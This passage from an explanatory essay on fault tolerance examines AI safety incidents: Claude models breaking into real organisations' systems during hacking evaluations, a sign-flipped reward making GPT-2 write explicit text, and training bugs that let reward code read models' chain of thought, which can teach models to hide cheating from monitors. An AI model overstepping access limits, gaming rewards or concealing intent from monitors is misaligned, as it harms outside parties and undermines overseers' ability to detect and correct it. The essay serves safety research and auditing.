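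Under the stricter version of the requirement, the outcome must be acceptable for every fault in F, however unlikely. This includes faults that someone causes deliberately. But if F covers only single flipped bits, an attacker can cause a fault outside it by flipping two. Anyone who claims that a system is tolerant should say whether they assume that somebody is looking for faults outside F.

Many attacks exploit a programmer's honest mistake. Russell and colleagues observe that resistance to low-level attacks is closely tied to freedom from bugs, and mention Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. The requirement covers the programmer's mistake, but a developer who plans only for accidents may badly underestimate how often it will matter. Misuse is different because it doesn't require a fault in the system, which can do exactly what its designers built it to do for someone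 with a harmful purpose.

### When the surroundings are faulty

A failure is harder to classify when the fault lies outside the model, in the environment where developers have placed it. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills.

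The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, supplied the test environment. Anthropic ran the models without the filters it adds to released versions, to measure what they could do. After OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents.

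Anthropic intended the machines to have no internet connection, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies they had one, and neither company knew. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and did not limit where they could look for the flag. When models came across real systems, they generally treated them as part of the exercise.

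Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, added a fourth incident, from January. The models differed in what they noticed and how they reacted.

| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised that the company was real | It continued in all four of its runs, and reached a database of real records |
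| Claude Mythos 5 | It noted that its plan would be a real attack on the real internet, then decided that the internet was simulated | It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and entered a security company's systems |
| An internal research model | It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and much later recognised a real company | It broke into outside systems, and stopped after recognising the company |
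| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It treated its targets as part of the exercise, with rare doubts | It tried eight times to abandon the task, and broke into an outside system |

### Was the setup at fault, or the models?

Anthropic has changed its assessment of the incidents. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). At the end of August it blamed both its security and the models. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

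There is plenty of evidence that the setup was at fault. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed, and the open connection was not the only fault. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a misconfiguration had broken the command for doing so. The research model started looking elsewhere only after it lost its target, when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. Anthropic later replayed that moment with instructions that offered a way to give up without penalty, and the model always gave up within four turns.

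Replays of the Opus 4.7 incident also suggest that clearer instructions would have helped. The model acted against the real company in about 69 percent of unmodified replays, and in none of those where Anthropic added a note from the operator prohibiting access.

The evidence against Mythos 5 itself is stronger. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and they judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, with extra signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of replays with or without the extra signs. It reliably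 dropped its original plan only when the output stated that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22 percent of replays.

The research model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the incident from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays.

These percentages come from edited records, and Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to classify the results, so the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute rates. Anthropic also produced the figures itself. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the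 investigation of the hacking incidents.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute helps to separate the two causes, because its internet connection was deliberate and so an accidental one can't explain what Mythos 5 did. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run it invented false identities to press a software developer to accept malicious code. When Anthropic later replayed this run, inserting an explicit warning about harm to real people before the attack cut the share of replays in which the model began it from 83 to 13 percent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent if it had explicit evidence that the developers were real. Three other models did better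 from a comparable starting point, beginning the attack in 0 to 13 percent of replays, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

In November, Anthropic tested six models in environments it had deliberately weakened. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), the rate at which models misused material from outside the permitted area was 25.8 percent for Mythos 5, 12.7 percent for its successor Mythos 5.1, and 0.6 to 1.6 percent for the newest models. The same kinds of fault therefore led to very different amounts of misconduct. The newest models may have behaved well partly because they suspected a test. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that they mentioned this suspicion in 43 to 67 percent of scenarios. Exame adds that the rates don't estimate how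 often models misbehave in everyday use.

Both the setup and the models were to blame, but only the setup had a fault, meaning a departure from the design. Whether the requirement covers the incidents depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the model alone, the open connection is part of the environment. The assumption φ was then false, and the requirement doesn't cover the incidents, just as it doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs. If the system is the whole evaluation, including the network and the prompts, then someone configured it wrongly and the requirement does cover them. The wider boundary is better because Anthropic and its partner chose and controlled the network. With the narrow one, a developer could excuse almost any misconfiguration by calling the misconfigured part the environment.

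The models' recklessness is a learned tendency, which the requirement doesn't count as a fault, but it strongly affects the value of the faulty system, V(P_f). A reckless model can't harm outsiders while its network is sealed. If a mistake opens the network, the model's conduct determines whether the mistake is only logged or leads to a break-in. Showing that a system tolerates a fault therefore also requires examining the weaknesses that the fault could expose. Anthropic expressed a similar view in September, writing that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

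The operators also noticed the incidents too late to limit the damage. In a letter to Anthropic posted on US Rep. Casar's website, the writers complain that the earliest incident then known, from April, went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident went unnoticed even longer, until Anthropic found it in August.

Anthropic has since asked its evaluation partners to check that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen. It has also asked them to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if someone misconfigures the network and leaves it open, whereas the old wording becomes false and may lead a model to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

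## What happens when a bug reverses the objective?

When a bug reverses the objective, training can make a capable model produce exactly what its developers wanted to avoid. One wrong sign in training code changes what training strengthens, unlike the open network in Anthropic's hacking tests, which had no effect on what the models had learned. The best-known case happened at OpenAI in or before 2019, to a version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than current ones.

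### The GPT-2 run

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a happy tone. Raters read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the happiest. A reward model learned from these choices, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly. When the code worked, 5,000 comparisons were enough for raters to prefer the trained model's text to the original model's 88 percent of the time, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019).

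During the project, a refactor (a reorganisation of the code meant to leave its behaviour unchanged) introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training strengthened whatever the reward model scored lowest. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it was continuing. Ziegler and colleagues found this remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

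### The penalty for drifting from the original model

Ziegler and colleagues had expected gibberish because a language model trained only to score well often ends up writing nonsense. In one test, they rewarded GPT-2 for text that an automatic classifier judged positive, with nothing to keep the text natural. The model continued very different passages with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier rated such output 99.97 percent positive.

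To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model. For a text y, let r(y) be its score, ρ(y) the probability that the original GPT-2 writes it, and π(y) the probability that the model in training writes it. Training maximises the average of

r(y) − β·log(π(y)/ρ(y)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model writes some text much more often than the original did, the logarithm is large and cancels part of the score. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the original. Developers still commonly include this penalty, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes, to stabilise training, preserve fluency and limit reward hacking.

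The best possible model under this objective has a simple form. In the notation of *FlipGuard* (2024), which includes the normalising sum Z, it is

π\*(y) = ρ(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z the sum of ρ(y)·e^(r(y)/β) over all texts.

Substituting this into the objective turns the average into

β·log Z − β·KL(π, π\*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π\*. The best model is the original with each text made more or less likely according to its score.

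### One wrong sign or two

Suppose GPT-2 can continue a passage with a kind text, a neutral one or an offensive one. The original model writes them with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Their scores are 1, 0 and −3, and β is 0.5. Correct training multiplies the first probability by e² (about 7.4), leaves the second unchanged and multiplies the third by e⁻⁶ (about 0.0025). Dividing each result by their total gives a probability of 0.88 for the kind text and nearly 0 for the offensive one.

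If a bug reverses the score but leaves the penalty intact, the multipliers become e⁻², 1 and e⁶. Since e⁶ is about 403, a rare text can become the usual output.

If the bug reverses the whole expression, including the penalty, the average becomes β·KL(π, π\*) − β·log Z, so training rewards the model for being as different as possible from the good model, π\*. It does best by always writing the text that π\* is least likely to produce. Among the three texts that would be the offensive one, but a real model can also write random strings. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words), and the continuations were 24 tokens long, which allows about 10¹¹³ different strings. The average string therefore has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹³, and training on the reversed expression favours strings like that over anything readable. The table adds one such string, with a score of 0.

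| Text | Original model | Correct training | Score reversed, penalty intact | Whole expression reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 50% | 88% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Neutral | 49% | 12% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Offensive | 1% | under 0.001% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Random string | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | 100% |

The outcome at OpenAI matches the column in which only the score is reversed, but the published description is hard to interpret. Ziegler and colleagues write that the bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually produce incoherent text, and that it also flipped the sign of the penalty. If each sign had flipped once, the whole expression would have been reversed to −r + β·log(π/ρ), and the model should have written gibberish.

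Their account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole expression. The bug then reversed the penalty by itself and reversed it again as part of the whole:

−(r + β·log(π/ρ)) = −r − β·log(π/ρ).

The score ends up reversed, but the penalty works normally. In a video script published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jai and Writer describe the same double reversal. They suggest that a single deleted minus sign could have caused it, if the code used the affected variable in both places, but add that OpenAI has never revealed the exact details. The double reversal is therefore an inference, although it fits everything Ziegler and colleagues report.

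Either reversal alone would have led to gibberish, which is useless but fairly harmless. Together they partly cancelled out, so training worked well towards the wrong goal. Engineers therefore can't assume that a second bug will make a faulty system less able to do harm.

The penalty kept the sentences readable but did little to restrict what the model wrote about. Suppose the original model wrote a certain kind of text a fraction p of the time. A model that writes only that kind of text, but otherwise keeps the original's habits, has a divergence of log(1/p). In their published sentiment runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to hold the divergence at about 10, which allows a model to write only a kind of text that the original produced once in 22,000 attempts.

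### How the raters' instructions made it worse

The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as "strongly negative", and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive. The reward model learns by predicting which of the four texts a rater will choose. If raters never choose a certain kind of text, training keeps pushing its score down relative to the others, so explicit text ended up below text that was merely sad or angry. (The formula Ziegler and colleagues print for this step is missing a minus sign of its own. A program that minimised it as printed would learn to give the chosen texts the lowest scores. Their results show that the actual code had it right.)

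In the three-text example, suppose the raters had treated offensive text as no worse than gloomy text and scored it −1 instead of −3. With the score reversed, the model would then write offensive text 12 percent of the time instead of 88. The strict instruction was sensible and would have worked with correct code, but because it made the score for offensive text so low, the reversed training strongly favored that text.

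### Why nobody stopped the run

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They proposed a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. With such a mechanism, any rater who saw that the output had gone wrong could have halted the training.

A cord of this kind works only if raters see the model's text during training. In what Ziegler and colleagues call online runs, raters judged text from the current model, and their answers kept updating the reward model. In offline runs, raters saw only text from the original GPT-2. The proposal to use a cord suggests that the faulty run was online.

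If so, the raters' ordinary answers could not have fixed the problem, because good judgements make the effects of a sign error worse. According to Jai and Writer, the more the raters condemned explicit text, the more strongly the faulty code encouraged it. A stop button would have helped because it doesn't depend on that code.

A program could also have monitored the run overnight. In online runs, Ziegler and colleagues regularly asked raters to choose among two texts from the original model and two from the current one, and OpenAI reports that answers typically came back in about 30 minutes. If the two models were equally good, raters would choose the original's text 20 times in a row only about once in a million tries. A program that halted training after such a streak would probably have stopped this run well before morning.

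Ziegler and colleagues recommended moving to batches for other reasons. In this approach, developers collect judgements, train on them with the reward model fixed, and then collect more. Online training was hard to debug because a bug in any part broke the whole process and it was difficult to work on one part at a time. Batches make bugs easier to find, but raters would not see the new model's text until a round of training was over, too late to stop that round by pulling a cord.

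### Keeping a good objective far from its opposite

Another response is to choose an objective whose reversal is not so bad. Yudkowsky argued for this in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, published in December 2017, well before OpenAI published its account. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broad abilities like those of people. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk that an AGI brings about something worse than quickly killing everyone. He argues that the design developers build should be far from any design that would do this.

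His example is an AGI that contains an exact statement of human values, V. If a bug flipped one sign, the AGI would maximise −V instead and seek out whatever people find most terrible. The statement of V is also dangerous because anyone trying to extort something from the AGI could threaten to bring about the worst outcome according to V.

Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy. The AGI maximises U = V + W, where W makes some pointless event, such as a particular string of characters appearing on a piece of paper, the worst possible outcome. If a stray particle flips the sign of U, the AGI fills the universe with these pieces of paper. Everyone still dies, but nothing worse happens. He rejects this because the AGI could work out that the event is likely to happen only because U includes it, and would have a reason to leave W out of any successor it builds. He suggests that W could instead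 penalise an event that people don't care about but that would occasionally happen anyway, with a weight small enough that the AGI spends little effort preventing it.

The GPT-2 bug points to a different weakness in decoys. The drift penalty had accidentally worked as a decoy because it made gibberish the worst possible output, so reversing the whole expression would have produced gibberish. But the bug reversed the two parts of the expression unequally, which removed the protection. Similarly, the decoy in U = V + W helps if an error reverses U. If the error reverses only V, the AGI maximises −V + W, so it still avoids the decoy and seeks outcomes where V is lowest.

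Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to leave out information about which outcomes are worse than death. An early AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved, so it would not need a full account of human values. If it learned from labelled examples, people would label death and everything worse the same way, as "bad". Reversing the objective could still be disastrous, but it would not single out outcomes worse than death.

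This protection has a drawback when the code is correct. Raising the offensive text's score from −3 to −1 in the three-text example cuts its share under a reversed score from 88 to 12 percent, but under correct training the model writes it about 55 times as often, or once in 3,000 texts. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a copy of the same essay, similarly objects that an AGI that can't tell death from something worse won't care which happens if it ever has to choose. Another reader doubts that a machine can learn what people value without learning equally well what they don't, because value is mostly a matter of comparison.

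Even if the design works, separation only limits how far a faulty system's value to people can fall. It does not keep that value above v_min, so the system still does not tolerate the bug. Yudkowsky accepts that anything powerful enough to save the world is close to something that would destroy it, and that for ordinary catastrophes, developers can probably do no better than prevent the errors. He wants extra distance from the very worst outcomes because they are a small target and easier to avoid.

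### Would developers notice in time?

Sceptics reply that nobody would overlook such a gross error. A system trained from scratch on a reversed objective will usually fail to learn anything useful. If it does learn, it will misbehave openly while still weak, and its developers will switch it off. On this view, a sign error does little harm beyond wasting computing time, and developers should worry more about bugs that leave a model's behaviour looking normal.

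The GPT-2 case supports part of this reply. The fault was obvious to anyone who read the output, the researchers found it, and the damage they report is one spoiled run. But they found it only when they looked at the end of training. GPT-2 could also already write fluent English when the faulty training began, so it only had to change what it wrote about. Developers still usually train language models for general abilities first and preferences afterwards, which weakens the argument that a reversed objective stops a system from becoming capable.

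The case also supports Yudkowsky's claim that a good objective can be one small mistake away from its opposite, and the model did produce the content that the instructions had singled out. It provides little evidence about his larger worry, because "maximally bad" meant bad by the standards of a rating sheet for short stories, and GPT-2 could only write. GPT-2 also could not hide the fault from its developers, which Taylor and colleagues feared a more capable learner would have an incentive to do.

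The strength of the sceptics' reply depends mostly on whether developers check for the error, and one check takes very little work. At the start of training the new model is identical to the original, so π/ρ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the whole expression should equal the score. Running the code on one cheerful and one grim continuation would have revealed the reversed score before the first training step. The same test would not reveal a reversed penalty, because the penalty is zero at that point whatever its sign. To find that error, developers have to repeat the test with a model that already differs from the original. They also have to repeat both tests after every change to the code, including changes that nobody expects to affect the reward.

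## What happens when a training bug weakens a safeguard unnoticed?

A training bug can weaken a safeguard without affecting how well the finished model works, so its developers may keep relying on a protection they have partly lost. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed bugs that were much harder to notice than the sign error in GPT-2. Their scoring code had been reading models' reasoning, which both companies had meant to keep out of the scoring.

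A training bug that weakens a safeguard does no harm until something else goes wrong. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of a model's harmful actions, and a bug lowers this to 50 percent. This makes no difference if the model never attempts a harmful action, but otherwise five times as many harmful actions get past the monitor.

### Why the reward code should not read the reasoning

Many current models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers search this text for signs of misbehaviour, usually with a second model as the monitor. OpenAI did this while training an agent to make programs pass their tests. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests, and did much better than one that read only the agent's actions and outputs.

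*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in monitoring a model's chain of thought, although this method misses some misbehaviour. The paper also warns that monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

Grading a model's reasoning can damage this safeguard. Suppose a model can solve a programming task honestly, which works 60 percent of the time, or cheat, which always passes the tests. If it cheats, it may or may not mention this in its reasoning.

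| What the model does | Average reward if the code reads only the answer | Average reward if a grader also reads the reasoning and punishes cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

If the grader scores only the answer, training encourages cheating but doesn't encourage hiding it, so developers can find the cheating in the model's reasoning and repair the task. If the grader also scores the reasoning, training removes cheating that the reasoning reveals and strengthens cheating that it doesn't mention. The monitor stops raising alarms, and developers may conclude that the cheating has stopped. This doesn't require any intent by the model, because training makes text that earns more reward more common.

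Training still shapes the reasoning when the reward code has no access to it. Reinforcement learning strengthens a piece of reasoning c according to the average reward of the answers a that follow it, E[R(a) | c], so reasoning that leads to good answers becomes more common, regardless of what it reveals. If the reward code also scores the reasoning, the average becomes E[R(a, c) | c], and rewording the reasoning can raise the reward without improving the answer.

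Anthropic expects that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning would make the model much better at keeping secrets. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, the company wanted to measure how well the model could keep a secret, but was wary of training it this way because it believed this would make the model unrealistically good at the test.

### Anthropic's errors

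Anthropic did not always have a clear rule about training on a model's reasoning, or chain of thought. It exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, to the training signal, apparently because its priorities about whether to avoid this were unclear. This was hardly a bug, since there was no definite design to depart from. By December 2025 the rule was explicit. In a correction to the Opus 4.5 system card (a report on the model's abilities and safety tests), Anthropic (2025) said it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

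Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed a violation. Because of a technical error, the reward had taken the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01 percent of training episodes (single attempts at a task). These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a misuse-related subject.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. The reward code had been able to read the reasoning in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were of three types:

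- operating a computer through its graphical interface
- office work
- a small set of science, technology, engineering and mathematics tasks.

In some cases the reasoning also reached reward models trained on human preferences. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and was later found to have affected 7.8 percent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's update doesn't say when the large error began or when someone found it, so how long it went unnoticed is uncertain. The February system card mentions only the small error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. The large error affected the same model and was at least 800 times as common, so presumably nobody at Anthropic knew about it yet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February, and the disclosure came six weeks after that. The large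 error therefore probably went unnoticed throughout the training of Opus 4.6 and for some time afterwards.

### Did Claude learn to hide its reasoning?

Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

Some of its test results fit that possibility. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18 percent of attempts, significantly more than earlier models when the monitor could read their reasoning. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a rise from about 0 to 3.8 percent on a narrower measure, limited to runs with long reasoning.

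We would expect these figures if grading had taught the models to leave things out. But the test includes an instruction to avoid suspicion, and a more capable model may just be better at following it. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would need to compare the model with a copy trained without the error, and it reports no such comparison.

Anthropic also tested whether the reasoning contained a hidden code. It trained one copy of the Opus 4.6 base model on 11,000 mathematical transcripts with their original reasoning, and another on the same transcripts with the reasoning paraphrased. Paraphrasing destroys most information hidden in word choice or punctuation, so if Opus 4.6 relied on such a code, the second copy should have done worse. The two performed about equally well. A similar test of Mythos Preview also showed no sign of a code.

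These results are reassuring about hidden codes in the model's reasoning, at least in mathematics, but they provide little evidence about omission. If a model has learned not to mention something, a paraphrase of its reasoning won't mention it either. The small error was concentrated late in training, and the transcripts for Opus 4.6 came from a version saved before training ended, so they may predate some of the error.

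Anthropic's safety argument for Mythos Preview depends only partly on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic says is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. It makes the weaker claim that Mythos Preview cannot do long chains of hidden reasoning, because each step has to be written out for the next one to build on it. If a subject never appears in the text, the model is probably not doing much step-by-step thinking about it. Anthropic concedes that some misconduct, such as subtly underperforming on purpose, may not need much of that kind of thinking.

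### Criticism of Anthropic's processes

Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI, worries more that the error was repeated than about its effect on these particular models. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding the small error, and warns that comparable mistakes with more powerful models could be fatal. Redwood expects more such mistakes as companies hand development work to AI systems.

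Redwood guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that noticing the large error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable check on new environments would have taken a couple of weeks. Redwood calls this wild speculation, since it has no inside knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The estimate of a few hours is still believable, because the error affected so many episodes.

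Redwood Research also gives reasons not to read too much into the incidents. Because Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning, protecting it was not a top priority, and Redwood believes the company takes more care over the central parts of its safety plan. One of the post's writers suspects that Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models mainly because Claude doesn't sharply separate its reasoning from its answers, rather than because of the incidents. Training that improves how the answers look would then also affect the reasoning. If so, a perfect barrier between the reasoning and the reward code would solve only part of the problem.

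Anthropic had already accepted much of the criticism in its April update. It wrote that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security did not pose significant safety risks at this model's level of capability, but reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Redwood praised Anthropic for disclosing the problem.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI soon disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake, which even well-informed outsiders could not detect from the models' behaviour.

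### OpenAI's investigation

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that language models acting as graders had read the reasoning of several recent models during training. It discovered this by checking earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect such exposure automatically. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of episodes.

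OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, which responded with *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, describing several of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI found that graders that could read the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders that could not read it agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

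In other experiments, researchers deliberately graded a model's reasoning to see how much grading it takes to change what the model writes. Various amounts of this training did not change the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

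Redwood mostly agreed, judging that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing these models. The results rule out a large, easily measured effect, but Redwood describes two ways a smaller one could have gone undetected.

The comparison between graders was too coarse to detect a weak influence. If two graders that cannot read the reasoning disagree on 3 percent of episodes only because their instructions differ, an extra 1 percent caused by the reasoning is hard to see. If the whole training run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood supposes, an affected share of 1.5 percent would be 150 billion tokens. If the reasoning changed the score in 1 percent of those cases, it would have influenced training on 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this could exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability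 declines. It would prefer OpenAI to report the average difference between graders that can read the reasoning and graders that cannot, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This measure shows how much of the training signal comes from the reasoning.

A harmful change could also be too specific to affect the monitorability score. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and the grader had penalized it only in those episodes. That is 15 episodes in every million. (The review gives ten times this figure, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish and otherwise reason as before, leaving the score unchanged. Redwood estimates a probability of perhaps 3 percent that the grading suppressed this or something similarly worrying.

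Even then, a monitor would probably recognise most attempts to do damage, because the model's reasoning about its actions would be as readable as before. But developers would lose an early warning that its goals were bad. Later models could also learn to leave their goals out of their reasoning, since OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones. The same could happen at Anthropic, which began Opus 4.6's training with reasoning written by earlier Claude models. Even a model trained entirely after the code is fixed may therefore have the same problem.

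OpenAI's staff told Redwood Research that they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely, but could not share their reasons. They added answers to Redwood's most important questions to the post before publishing it. Redwood found the post reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI, but not for those who suspect the company of choosing favourable evidence.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning as instructed in only 0.3 percent of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A typical instruction was to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. These results offer limited reassurance because they measure deliberate control, and a model that cannot avoid a word on request could still have lost a habit that training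 punished.

### How many episodes to inspect

The simplest way to find such a bug is to look at exactly what the reward code receives in some randomly chosen episodes. If the bug affects a share p of episodes, the chance that n independent samples include at least one affected episode is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this to the disclosed errors, using the upper limit of 0.01 percent for the small one and assuming that OpenAI's figure refers to the whole training run.

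| Error | Share of episodes | Chance of finding it in 100 episodes | Episodes needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's large error | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| OpenAI's error in GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Anthropic's small error | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Redwood Research similarly suggests that auditing 100 random inputs would probably have revealed the large error, provided the auditor knew that exposed reasoning counted as a fault. Knowing this matters more than reading attentively. An auditor who overlooked half of the affected episodes they read would still have a 98 percent chance of finding the large error in 100 samples, but one who thought the reward code was supposed to read the reasoning would never report it, however many samples they checked.

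Purely random sampling is inefficient for finding rare bugs. Redwood suggests concentrating some audits on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. If all the episodes with the small error had fallen in the last 5 percent of training, they would have made up 0.2 percent of the episodes there, and about 1,500 samples from that part would have given a 95 percent chance of finding one.

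A team can do better still by sampling one episode from every training environment, because the fault is usually in an environment's code. If a faulty environment exposes the reasoning in every episode, one episode is enough to reveal the fault, however rarely training uses that environment. A company with 2,000 environments would then need 2,000 samples instead of 30,000. It could also take them before training starts, when a random sample of training episodes may not be available.

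### Altering only the reasoning

Redwood also proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to read the episodes. A program takes a finished episode, changes the reasoning, leaves the answer and everything else as they were, and runs the reward code on both versions. If the code has no access to the reasoning, then

R(a, c) = R(a, c′)

for every altered reasoning c′. With ordinary deterministic code, a single difference proves that the reasoning affects the reward.

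Language models used as graders complicate the test, because they may give the same episode different scores on different occasions. Suppose the scores vary with a standard deviation of one point on a ten-point scale, and the altered reasoning shifts them by 0.1 points on average. By the usual formula for comparing two averages, a tester needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

scores for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift at the 5 percent significance level. For a shift of a whole point, 16 would do.

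Swapping one innocent chain of thought for another will not expose a grader that punishes only admissions of cheating, because the score will not change. Testers should therefore insert the kinds of statement they most want models to keep making, such as "I will cheat on this test". OpenAI's comparison of graders could miss the same problem, because graders can agree closely on ordinary episodes but differ on rare confessions.

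A tester can more easily detect whether the reasoning reaches the grader than whether it changes the score. The tester can insert a random string into the reasoning and search for it in everything the grader receives. Finding the string once shows that the barrier has failed, even if the grader ignores it. This check can't detect reasoning that an earlier step has summarised or translated, so it is best to use it with the alteration test. Both are easy enough to run on every environment whenever someone changes its code.

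### Repairing the damage

Redwood thinks OpenAI's detection system may prevent this error from recurring there. At Anthropic, the specification that rewards and environments must now follow could include the rule about reasoning, which would give automatic tests something definite to check.

Monitorability may decline even when the code is correct, however. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The study behind the figures for GPT-5.4 Thinking had found that one form of reinforcement learning greatly reduced this control, so the effect seems to depend on the kind of training. OpenAI now expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This matters more to OpenAI than to Anthropic,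 because OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases (its arguments that a system is safe enough) and has relied partly on models' reasoning to achieve it. A general decline in monitorability would also make bugs harder to notice, since developers could mistake a bug's effect for the expected trend.

It may be possible to restore some of what training has removed. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, the average of

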